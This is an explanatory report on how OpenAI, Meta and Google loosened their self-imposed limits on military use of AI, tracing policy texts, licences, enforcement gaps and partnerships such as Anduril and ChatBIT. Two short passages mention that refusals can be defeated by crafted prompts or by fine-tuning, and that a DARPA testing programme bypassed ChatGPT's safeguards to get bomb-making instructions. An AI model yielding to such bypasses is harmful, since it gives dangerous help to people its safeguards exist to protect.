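# How OpenAI, Meta and Google reversed their own limits on military use of AI, 2024–2025

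## The restrictions and where they came from, 2014–2023

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three leading AI developers loosened their own limits on military use. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers. Meta exempted the United States and its allies from a similar ban in the licence for its Llama models. The licence still contained the ban when Meta announced the exemption (Fortune, 2024). Google removed a list of applications, including weapons, that it had promised in 2018 not to pursue.

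No law required the companies to adopt these limits. Each company chose its own wording and type of document, and the type of document largely determined who could later change the limit and who, if anyone, could hold the company to it.

### Who controls each kind of rule

AI principles are a company's public statement of what it will and will not do with AI. The company writes them alone and can replace them by editing a web page. Nobody signs them, so nobody can sue for breach of contract if the company breaks them. In practice, enforcement depends on managers, who can turn down projects, and staff, who can refuse to work on them.

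A usage policy has more legal weight. It sets rules for customers who use, over the internet, models hosted on the developer's servers. Customers accept the policy when they sign up, and the developer can cut off those who break it. The developer can also rewrite it. Under the 14 November version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI could change its usage policies by posting new ones on its website. It had to give customers thirty days' notice only if it alone judged that a change materially affected their rights or obligations. Most other changes took effect on posting. A business that had signed an order form with OpenAI kept the policies it had signed under, apart from changes needed to comply with the law and features launched later. The terms therefore gave customers some protection against a sudden new prohibition. They excluded any rights for third parties, so a person with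 an interest in keeping an old prohibition, such as a civilian in a war zone, had no protection against its removal.

An acceptable use policy is the list of forbidden uses attached to a model licence. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters users can download and run without the developer's servers. On paper, these terms can be harder to change than a usage policy. The *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022), which covered a language model Meta offered to researchers, required both sides to sign any amendment, though Meta could end the licence at any time by giving notice. For its later Llama 2 models, Meta made the policy part of the licence by pointing to a web page that Meta maintains. Even a two-signature rule mainly protects the licensee, and does little to stop a developer from waiving a ban it no longer wants or releasing its next model under a milder one.

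Such a policy is hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveyed the rules of 30 developers, covering both hosted and open-weight models, and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. The developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. They mostly could not enforce them on open-weight models, because they have few ways of seeing what happens on somebody else's computer. It is also unclear whether copyright, on which these licences rest, covers trained models. Klyman nevertheless expects corporate licensees to comply, since their lawyers will want to avoid the risk. If that is right, a military clause in an open licence restrains an American defence contractor much more than a hostile army.

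A negotiated contract differs from a published policy in that the customer helps write it. Neither side can amend it alone, and either can go to court or arbitration over a breach, so it is sturdier than a policy. But the parties usually keep the terms private and may agree on looser terms than those in the public policy. Klyman raises the possibility that a developer whose policy excludes weapons makers could still negotiate custom terms with one. From 2025 onwards, developers tried to keep military limits mainly through contracts of this kind with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

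Finally, a developer can train a model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal, and developers often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The developer decides what to train for and can produce another version with different limits. These limits apply automatically to each request, but users can sometimes defeat them with carefully worded prompts or with further training that removes the refusals, which anyone who holds the weights can do unobserved. Training is also poorly suited to enforcing a ban on military use as such. A model can learn to recognise a question about building a bomb, but a request to summarise a maintenance manual gives little sign that the user works for an air force.

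### Google, from DeepMind to the 2018 principles

The earliest of the limits dates from January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010. Hassabis has said in interviews that the founders set a condition that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named.

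The founders were able to negotiate this condition because Google wanted their company. They had less leverage once the sale closed and they became Google employees. The companies never published the wording, so outsiders cannot tell what counted as DeepMind's technology once Google began using its research in Google products. The question became harder to answer in April 2023, when Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. The condition applied only to DeepMind, so the rest of Google remained free to take military work, as it did in 2017.

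That work was for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in April 2017 to use machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, because there was more footage than human analysts could watch. Google's role in supplying some of the technology became public in March 2018. The company defended the work by saying that the software flagged images for people to review and served non-offensive purposes. But thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the eventual number of signatures at more than 4,000. Around the start of June, Google said that it would not renew the contract, and a week later, on 7 June,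 it announced its principles, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

The timing shows that the protest led Google to act. Google had no general rule against military AI before the protest, and it published one within about three months of the story breaking.

The post, *AI at Google: our principles*, set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, followed by a list of four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue". One item covered "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another covered "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". A third covered technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The remaining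 item covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but Google reserved the right to proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

The weapons item depends on a technology's "principal purpose", regardless of who the customer is. It rules out a missile's guidance system but allows a cloud database, even if an army stores a list of targets there, because the database's main function is not to injure people. The words "or implementation" widen the test slightly to cover general tools that somebody has set up mainly to hurt people, while "directly" narrows it by excluding tools that contribute to injury only indirectly. Whether the item covered Project Maven, whose software labelled vehicles in drone footage, is disputed. If the software's principal purpose was labelling, Google could have kept the contract. The protesters saw the labelling as one step in choosing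 whom to strike. Google did not mention Maven in the post or say which reading it had adopted.

Other parts of the text also left Google a good deal of room. The company said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. One factor it would weigh in judging a use was whether it was offering a general-purpose tool or building something custom, which suggests that off-the-shelf products would be approved more easily. The surveillance item relied on "internationally accepted norms" without naming any.

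Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the same post, he promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". An undated later copy, Google's *AI Principles*, adds under the list of forbidden applications: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Readers of that version could see that the list was provisional, but they had little warning that Google would drop it altogether.

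In July 2018, six weeks after the principles, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a pledge with a narrower subject and stronger wording. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. More than 2,000 individuals and some 160 organisations signed. Google did not sign as a company, but DeepMind did, and DeepMind's three founders and Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, signed as individuals. The pledge had no monitoring and no procedure for a signatory who broke it or changed employer, so signatories were held to it mostly by their reputation among colleagues.

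### OpenAI and Meta, 2022–2023

Neither OpenAI nor Meta had an episode comparable to Google's Project Maven. Their bans appeared in the small print released with their language models, without an announcement like Google's, so the bans are harder to date.

OpenAI kept a changelog for its customer rules that goes back to February 2021. In the entry for 15 February 2023, preserved in a copy of *Usage policies* (2023), the company recorded that it had merged two older policies into one and given more specific guidance on what it disallowed in industries it considered high-risk. That edition prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and, separately, "high risk government decision-making", but the copy lacks the examples that belonged under these headings. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) quoted "Military and warfare" from the page on 8 May 2023, so the ban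 in those words existed by then. It was probably introduced in the February rewrite, though an earlier edition may have contained something similar.

Meta already banned military use in the OPT-175B licence of May 2022. It announced the model that month (Meta, 2022), and the licence file on Hugging Face, which hosts the smaller models of the family, is dated 16 May (Hugging Face, 2022). The licence forbade use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology", and the same sentence ruled out surveillance, biometric processing and any commercial purpose. Meta gave up little by including the military clause, because the licence allowed only non-commercial research and a defence contractor could not have used the model for its business anyway. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, written for the first Llama model in early 2023, repeated the clause word for word.

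When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it dropped its ban on commercial use but kept its ban on military use. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) allowed most companies to build products on the model. Meta moved the military ban into the acceptable use policy and lengthened it. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* ruled out uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", together with anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export controls on defence goods. The mention of arms-export rules suggests that Meta was at least as worried about legal liability as about war, but it gave no reasons in the policy.

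OpenAI's and Meta's clauses were ambiguous in the same way, because each listed military use as an example under a broader heading about physical harm. Meta placed it among activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reproduced OpenAI's wording as it stood until 10 January 2024, which banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, "including" weapons development and "military and warfare". The more natural reading is that the drafters regarded all military use as dangerous, though an army's lawyer could argue that the ban covered only dangerous military uses and not, for example, drafting a procurement form. OpenAI seems to have read its own rule as covering all military use. Just after the deletion, it described the old text as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", in remarks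 that NBC San Diego carried.

By April 2024, when Klyman finished collecting policies, only seven of the 30 developers, including OpenAI and Meta, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google did not, though its rules for users of its generative models forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Those rules, which customers had accepted, partly matched the surveillance item in Google's principles. They had no counterpart to its promise about weapons, which concerned what Google itself would design or deploy.

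### How firmly the companies applied them

The best evidence that Google's principles constrained the company is its withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for JEDI, a single cloud-computing contract with the Pentagon worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government security certifications it did not have. The second reason weakens the evidence, because Google might have lost the competition, or been unable to perform the contract, whatever its principles. Still, by publicly citing its principles four months after adopting them, Google told the Pentagon and its own staff that those principles could cost it business.

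The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, shared among several suppliers. Google won a place on it in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, even though its list of forbidden applications was still in force. The most likely explanation is that the principal purpose test did not rule out general cloud computing, which is not a weapon even when the Pentagon buys it.

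Google had already relied on much the same distinction in Israel. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has maintained that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Some employees still protested against it. In 2023 The Intercept reported that Google was selling AI services to Israel's defence ministry, and cited this as an example of public ethics principles that meant little in practice. The text of the principles does not fully support that judgement. Google had said from the start that it would work with militaries, and selling to a defence ministry does not by itself breach any item on the list. Whether a particular use did so depends on what the ministry ran on the service, which Google could not easily find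 out because it had chosen to sell general tools.

Meta's means of controlling who used its models changed from one model to the next. It could enforce the licence for OPT-175B by choosing who got access. By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the model, and Meta had granted access to 668, including about 300 universities. Meta meant to screen applicants for the first Llama in the same way, but within about a week of its release in early 2023, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. The licence treated anyone who used the software as having agreed to its terms, including the military clause, but Meta had no list of those users. The ban on military use then depended on voluntary compliance, even more so after the broad release of Llama 2.

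OpenAI was in a much stronger position to enforce its limits, since its models ran on servers that it or its partner Microsoft controlled. Its policy allowed it to suspend accounts for repeated or serious violations. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the American armed forces and spy agencies, told a conference that his agency was looking at ChatGPT and expected such tools to help its analysts with predictions. The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would permit this and how it would enforce its ban. A spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the silence as proof of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". OpenAI could have said it would enforce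 its published ban without committing itself to anything new, though a company may have ordinary reasons for not discussing a hypothetical customer.

Evidence from later that year suggests that the ban had gaps. In October 2023 Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor and a major defence contractor, gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar on how the department could use OpenAI's tools for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance. Progressive Hub republished The Intercept's account of the slides. The sales presentation does not prove that anyone used the tools, but Gizmodo later carried a report that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Microsoft while the ban was in place. Sales through resellers are a general gap in usage policies. The customer deals with the reseller's terms, and Klyman found little evidence that companies distributing other developers'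 models had built the means to enforce those developers' rules.

The Pentagon also used ChatGPT directly. According to The Washington Times (2024), a programme at its research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got bomb-making instructions from it. The programme was testing the model for weaknesses, which many people would want a government to do, but a ban on military use with no exception for research would seem to cover this work. The Washington Times also described confusion over whether OpenAI's projects with the Pentagon broke the company's own rules. The Intercept looked through custom chatbots that users had built on ChatGPT and found signs that American military personnel were already using them for paperwork. There is no public record of OpenAI suspending a military account under the ban.

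## January 2024: OpenAI removes its ban on military use

OpenAI replaced its usage policy on 10 January 2024. The old policy forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new policy, OpenAI told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It kept weapons as an example but removed "military and warfare".

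The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of both versions of the policy. An appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces the parts of the old list relevant to war, along with the examples under OpenAI's separate ban on "high risk government decision-making". Those examples were law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. None concerns the armed forces, so the ban on military use depended almost entirely on the line OpenAI deleted.

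OpenAI also added some prohibitions. It extended the weapons example from developing weapons to developing or using them, and it banned injuring people, destroying property and "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". The new rules were at least as strict as the old ones for a private militia, but they gave armies more room because they banned harmful acts rather than military use as a whole. Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, already wrote its rules this way. The extracts from its policy in the same appendix forbid designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, and do not mention military customers.

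### How OpenAI presented the change

In the policy's changelog, OpenAI wrote that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". This was accurate but incomplete. Users could by then build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and OpenAI divided its rules into one list for everybody, one for developers and one for people who offered GPTs in its store. With so many changes made at once, the removal of the ban on military use was easy to overlook.

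Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, published a summary of the changes by a volunteer, Brice Bai. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) states that the universal list "integrated the preexisting restrictions", with some rephrasing and added examples. It covers profanity in the names of GPTs and a ban on GPTs for romantic companionship, but not the deletion of "military and warfare".

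The Intercept reported the deletion on Friday 12 January, two days after the new text took effect. Until then the change had mostly gone unnoticed, according to The Information.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others." He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, saying only that the listed acts, such as developing or using weapons, were off limits to the military as well. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

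The trade site Verdict carried a fuller version of this second statement. OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure and industry depend on. The company said it had been unclear whether its previous policy, which banned "military" use, would have allowed such work. The Washington Times reported more bluntly that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Pentagon could proceed.

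The DARPA explanation is more believable than the claim that OpenAI rewrote the policy for readability, and it undercuts that claim. If OpenAI dropped a rule so that it could do work the rule might have forbidden, it changed the substance of its policy as well as the style. "Already working" also implies that the collaboration began before anyone had settled whether the rules permitted it. Yet OpenAI described the old text as essentially a blanket prohibition, which would seem to clearly cover work with a Pentagon agency. Perhaps nobody at the company had ever had to decide what the ban covered. That would be consistent with its failure to answer in 2023, when The Intercept asked whether a military intelligence agency could use ChatGPT.

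The DARPA project also does not explain why the change was so broad. OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it deleted the whole item, which allowed many other kinds of military work it had not mentioned.

### Four requests under the old and new texts

To see the effect of the deletion, suppose that people working for the Pentagon want to use OpenAI's models for the jobs below.

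| Request | Text until 10 January 2024 | Text from 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Find bugs in open-source software for DARPA | Forbidden if the ban covered all military work, otherwise allowed | Allowed |
| Draft procurement paperwork | Forbidden if the ban covered all military work, otherwise allowed | Allowed |
| Rank strike targets for a human to approve | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Steer an armed drone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

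Finding bugs for DARPA is military work if the customer determines what counts as military. If the old ban covered only physically dangerous military work, it did not cover this request, because looking for flaws in widely used software probably makes people safer. In the new text, only the security clause comes close to applying, but it prohibits only "unauthorized" activity, and anyone may inspect open-source code. The clause would be harder to apply if a military hacking unit used the same bug to break into a foreign network, because the unit would have its own government's authorization but not the network owner's, and the clause does not specify whose is required.

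Procurement paperwork raises the same doubt about the old text. The new one seems to allow it even when the order is for missiles, because buying a weapon is neither developing nor using one. (OpenAI closed this gap in 2025.)

On any reading, the old policy forbade ranking strike targets, because it is military work and people may die as a result. The new policy has two plausible readings. On one, an officer who consults a ranking to decide whom to bomb is, in ordinary English, using the service to harm others. On the other, the use is allowed because the model only sorts information, while the officer makes the decision and a separate weapon causes the injury. Google had defended its work on Project Maven in much the same way. Felix repeated the policy's wording to The Intercept without choosing between these readings.

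Steering an armed drone is the only one of these requests that the new text covers better than the old. Flying a drone is not "weapons development", the example in the old policy, so the old ban on it depended on the military item and the general heading about physical harm. "Develop or use weapons" covers it directly. But as The Intercept pointed out, ChatGPT could not manoeuvre a drone or fire a missile in January 2024. The new policy was therefore clearest about a use that was not yet possible, while it remained vague about military analysis, which ChatGPT could at least attempt.

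### The dispute over the narrower rule

The Intercept asked three specialists about the change, and all of them were critical, for different reasons.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, thought OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality. Weapons development and warfare are lawful to various extents, she said, so a rule that emphasises compliance with the law leaves room for them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the new policy still banned developing weapons, even where the law allowed it. Her argument about reliability is stronger. Language models show bias and confidently state falsehoods, and she expected that using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. Khlaaf had written a paper with OpenAI researchers in 2022 that flagged the risk of military use, so the company knew of the concern.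 The Pentagon shared some of that concern. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said most commercially available AI systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the department's ethical principles.

Unreliable output is a good reason to keep a model away from target lists, but a weaker one for keeping it away from purchase orders, where a clerk can check the draft and a mistake usually costs only money.

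Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, expected the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" to let OpenAI support the operational systems around a weapon, such as command and control. She said it would be "disingenuous" to help build these systems while claiming no part in weapons, because a weapon cannot work without them. Her argument also applies to the purchase orders, and The Intercept extended it to any task that helps an institution whose main purpose is lethality.

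OpenAI replied that the old wording hindered harmless or beneficial work. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, agreed that such work exists and gave Verdict the example of budgeting tools. The disagreement is about whether helping an armed force run better counts as helping it fight. If it does, hardly any military work is harmless and only a ban on military customers would be enough; otherwise, the old ban was too broad. OpenAI's own example does little to settle this, because secure open-source software benefits civilians at least as much as soldiers. A person could approve of the DARPA project and still object to planning software for an air force.

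Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected that the remaining language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza. A ban on harm is harder to enforce than a ban on military customers, because the developer needs to know what customers do with the output, not mostly just who they are, and an army has good reasons not to tell. There is no public record of OpenAI having enforced its earlier ban on military use.

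### What OpenAI did under the new rule

OpenAI did not announce any work with weapons makers for most of 2024. In October, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) described how it chose government projects. Its product policy and national security teams led a formal review of each proposed use against the usage policy and company values that included safety and accountability. The uses it had in mind included scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. The company summarised its policy as a ban on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. This summary left out the ban on *using* weapons, though the policy had not changed.

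On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril, an American weapons maker, announced a partnership. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) contrasted the deal with Google's retreat from Pentagon work a few years earlier, and reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

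The full announcement, reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, concerned systems that defend troops against drones. The companies would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and explore using them to combine urgent information quickly, reduce operators' workload and improve their understanding of the situation. They aimed to improve the systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help ensure that OpenAI's technology protected American military personnel.

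Whether this complied with the policy depends on the word "respond". Detecting and assessing a drone resembles ranking strike targets, because in both cases a model informs a decision and a person or another machine acts on it. Responding may mean shooting the drone down. That need not hurt anyone, since no one is aboard, but an interceptor is a weapon and a drone is property, and OpenAI's rules forbade using weapons and destroying property. The company could argue that its models would only supply information, or that "harm" does not include stopping an attack. The second argument has moral appeal, but the published rule contained no exception for defence. The announcement promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols" but did not specify what the models would be barred from doing.

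The changelog has no entry between 10 January 2024 and 29 January 2025, so OpenAI evidently thought the January 2024 text already allowed the partnership. The January 2025 entry records only a clarification of prohibitions under applicable laws. Suchman had predicted almost exactly this kind of work eleven months before the partnership.

On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work with American public bodies under one name. Its first new partnership was a pilot programme with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI described the work as mostly administrative: improving how service members and their families get health care, making data on programmes and purchasing easier to examine, and supporting cyber defence. But the contract also covered frontline warfighting, according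 to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

OpenAI said that all uses under the contract "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines", which still banned developing or using weapons. The customer and the public had to rely on OpenAI's interpretation of that ban, and OpenAI had already interpreted it as allowing anti-drone systems.

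### From a ban to a system of approvals

OpenAI revised the policy again with effect from 29 October 2025, tightening the general rule. The new version, preserved in a copy of OpenAI's page, prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. This covered the paperwork for a missile order, which the January 2024 text had seemed to allow. OpenAI also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review.

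The revision also added a rule that matters more for armed forces, barring customers from using the services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This partly restored the rule that OpenAI had deleted in 2024, because it again restricted a field of activity as well as particular harms. A soldier with an ordinary ChatGPT account now needed permission for work that the January 2024 policy had not prohibited. The new policy did not include OpenAI's criteria for granting permission. In the changelog, OpenAI described the revision as creating "a universal set of policies" across its products and did not mention the approval rule.

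The approval rule did not stop OpenAI from making broad military agreements. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to provide ChatGPT to the Pentagon for "all lawful uses", though with the model's standard safeguards still in place.

The current text took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI recorded it in the changelog on 21 October, and the entry mentioned the national security provisions, so outsiders had a month's warning, which they did not get in January 2024. The ban on developing, buying or using weapons remains, and the approval rule now covers law enforcement too. Under a new passage, OpenAI "may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions" to certain restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The passage does not list those restrictions.

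OpenAI still requires every customer to keep human judgment over the use of force and bans mass domestic surveillance, among other requirements. These come from principles that OpenAI published in July 2026 and has now built into the policy. In them, OpenAI argues that governments answerable to their publics should decide how states use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". It also rejects a general line between attack and defence, because people can describe the same operation as either. The Anduril partnership is an example, since a system that protects troops from drones can also protect them while they advance.

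The principles change the answers to the four requests again:

- **Finding bugs for DARPA** needs approval if it counts as a national security purpose. OpenAI would very likely give it, as it names cyber defence among the areas where it is expanding government work.
- **Procurement paperwork** needs an exception if the purchase is a weapon. For boots or office chairs, the answer depends on whether OpenAI regards routine military administration as a national security purpose, which the policy does not define.
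- **Ranking strike targets** is possible with approval. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though OpenAI promises heightened scrutiny of systems that perform critical parts of the process.
- **Steering an armed drone** is also possible in some circumstances, at least under the principles.

The principles are more specific than anything OpenAI had previously published that would apply to ranking strike targets. They require human judgment to be meaningful in practice, and warn that reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. An officer with a few seconds to approve each name on a long list would probably not meet this requirement, though one with the underlying evidence and time to reject a recommendation might.

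OpenAI's position on the armed drone has changed most. Both the old policy and its January 2024 replacement ruled it out. In its principles, OpenAI refuses to support systems that find and attack targets on their own unless people have authorised them to an appropriate degree and set their operating limits. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and area of the operation, and other constraints, but appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". OpenAI could therefore support a drone that chose its own targets within those limits, even though it would be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

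OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists a restriction in the Pentagon contract against using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. OpenAI calls this consistent with the principles, and the two are compatible, but the contract as OpenAI describes it is stricter. It rules out a use that the principles would allow under some conditions, so another approved government could in theory receive broader permission than the Pentagon.

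OpenAI expects its decisions on particular cases to build up into "case law" that makes the principles clearer. It has promised to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but has not promised to publish them. In 2023 anyone could read in the usage policy that OpenAI forbade its customers to rank strike targets, but now the public can learn only that OpenAI might approve it.

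## November 2024: Meta exempts the United States and its allies from the Llama ban

On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that American government agencies, including those working on defence and national security, could use its Llama models, as could the companies supporting them. Meta left the text of its acceptable use policy unchanged, so it still forbade such work, but made an exception for selected governments. OpenAI's deletion ten months earlier had changed the rule for every customer.

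Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats Llama 2's ban on uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Users also agree not to let others use the model in these ways. This affects companies such as Amazon, which hosts Llama for its customers. If Amazon knowingly rented the model to an air force, both would breach the policy, so exempting only government agencies would have achieved little.

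Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exemption in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He named fourteen partners, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the data-analysis company Palantir, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic opened its Claude models to American defence agencies at about the same time, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

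### What the partners were doing with Llama

Most of the uses Clegg described were office work. Oracle was building a tool to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its AI Factory, its in-house system for developing AI, to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. But Lockheed would find it hard to use Llama in its main business without an exemption, because the policy covers anything "related to" military use or controlled defence goods, and much of what the company makes is controlled.

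Scale AI, a data company backed by Meta, was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg called the partners' uses "responsible and ethical" but did not say what uses would not qualify.

He also did not mention the acceptable use policy, so it is unclear how much of it Meta had waived. The policy separately forbids creating malicious code, for example. If the vulnerabilities Scale's customers look for include software flaws, a team that wrote an exploit would seem to break that rule even with the military clause waived. Another item covers "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". This could ban developing only illegal weapons, which would not include Lockheed's missiles, or developing any weapon.

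From late 2024, Meta also allowed national security uses of Llama by the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and by their private contractors. On 23 September 2025 (Galvin, 2025, for Euronews), it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan (2025) said in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government".

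### The Chinese military researchers

On 1 November 2024, three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built on an older Llama model. The article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had adapted Llama into a system called ChatBIT, meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions to support operational decisions. They hoped to later use it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

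The paper is good evidence that Chinese military researchers wanted to use Llama, but weak evidence that they gained much from it. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They did not say whether the system was in service. Reuters also found a paper by two researchers at a state aviation company with ties to the army, who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and another paper that described using Llama for police intelligence.

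Accounts differ on which model ChatBIT was built on. Reuters called it Llama 2 13B but gave its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, which fits the earlier date. Meta banned military use of both models, but if the researchers used the first Llama, they could have taken it from the 2023 leak without dealing with Meta.

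Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also said it took measures to prevent misuse.

Montgomery was right about the policy, but Meta could do little about the breach. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has a complete working copy that Meta cannot switch off or recall. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what users put into a downloaded model or get out of it unless they share or publish this. It asks the public to report violations by email. ChatBIT became known because its makers wrote a paper about it. If a military kept its work secret, Meta would have nothing to find. In a July 2025 commentary on the case, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, urged governments for this reason to pay closer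 attention to military uses of open models.

Meta can still enforce its licence to some extent where it can identify the user and a court is willing to hear the case. It could sue an American contractor, or ask a hosting company to stop serving it. Neither step works well against an army institute in Beijing, which has no American business to lose, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to help Meta.

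The Chinese army's use of Llama despite the ban helps Meta's case for the exemption, since keeping the ban in full would have denied the model to the Pentagon's suppliers without stopping that use.

The announcement was probably not just a reaction to the Reuters story, because Meta can hardly have arranged fourteen partnerships over a weekend, and Lockheed had already built Llama into its systems. But the story may well have influenced the timing and the tone. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the story by calling for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) quoted him as saying the bill was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Meta had a strong interest in showing Congress that open models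 also helped the American military.

### An exception outside the licence

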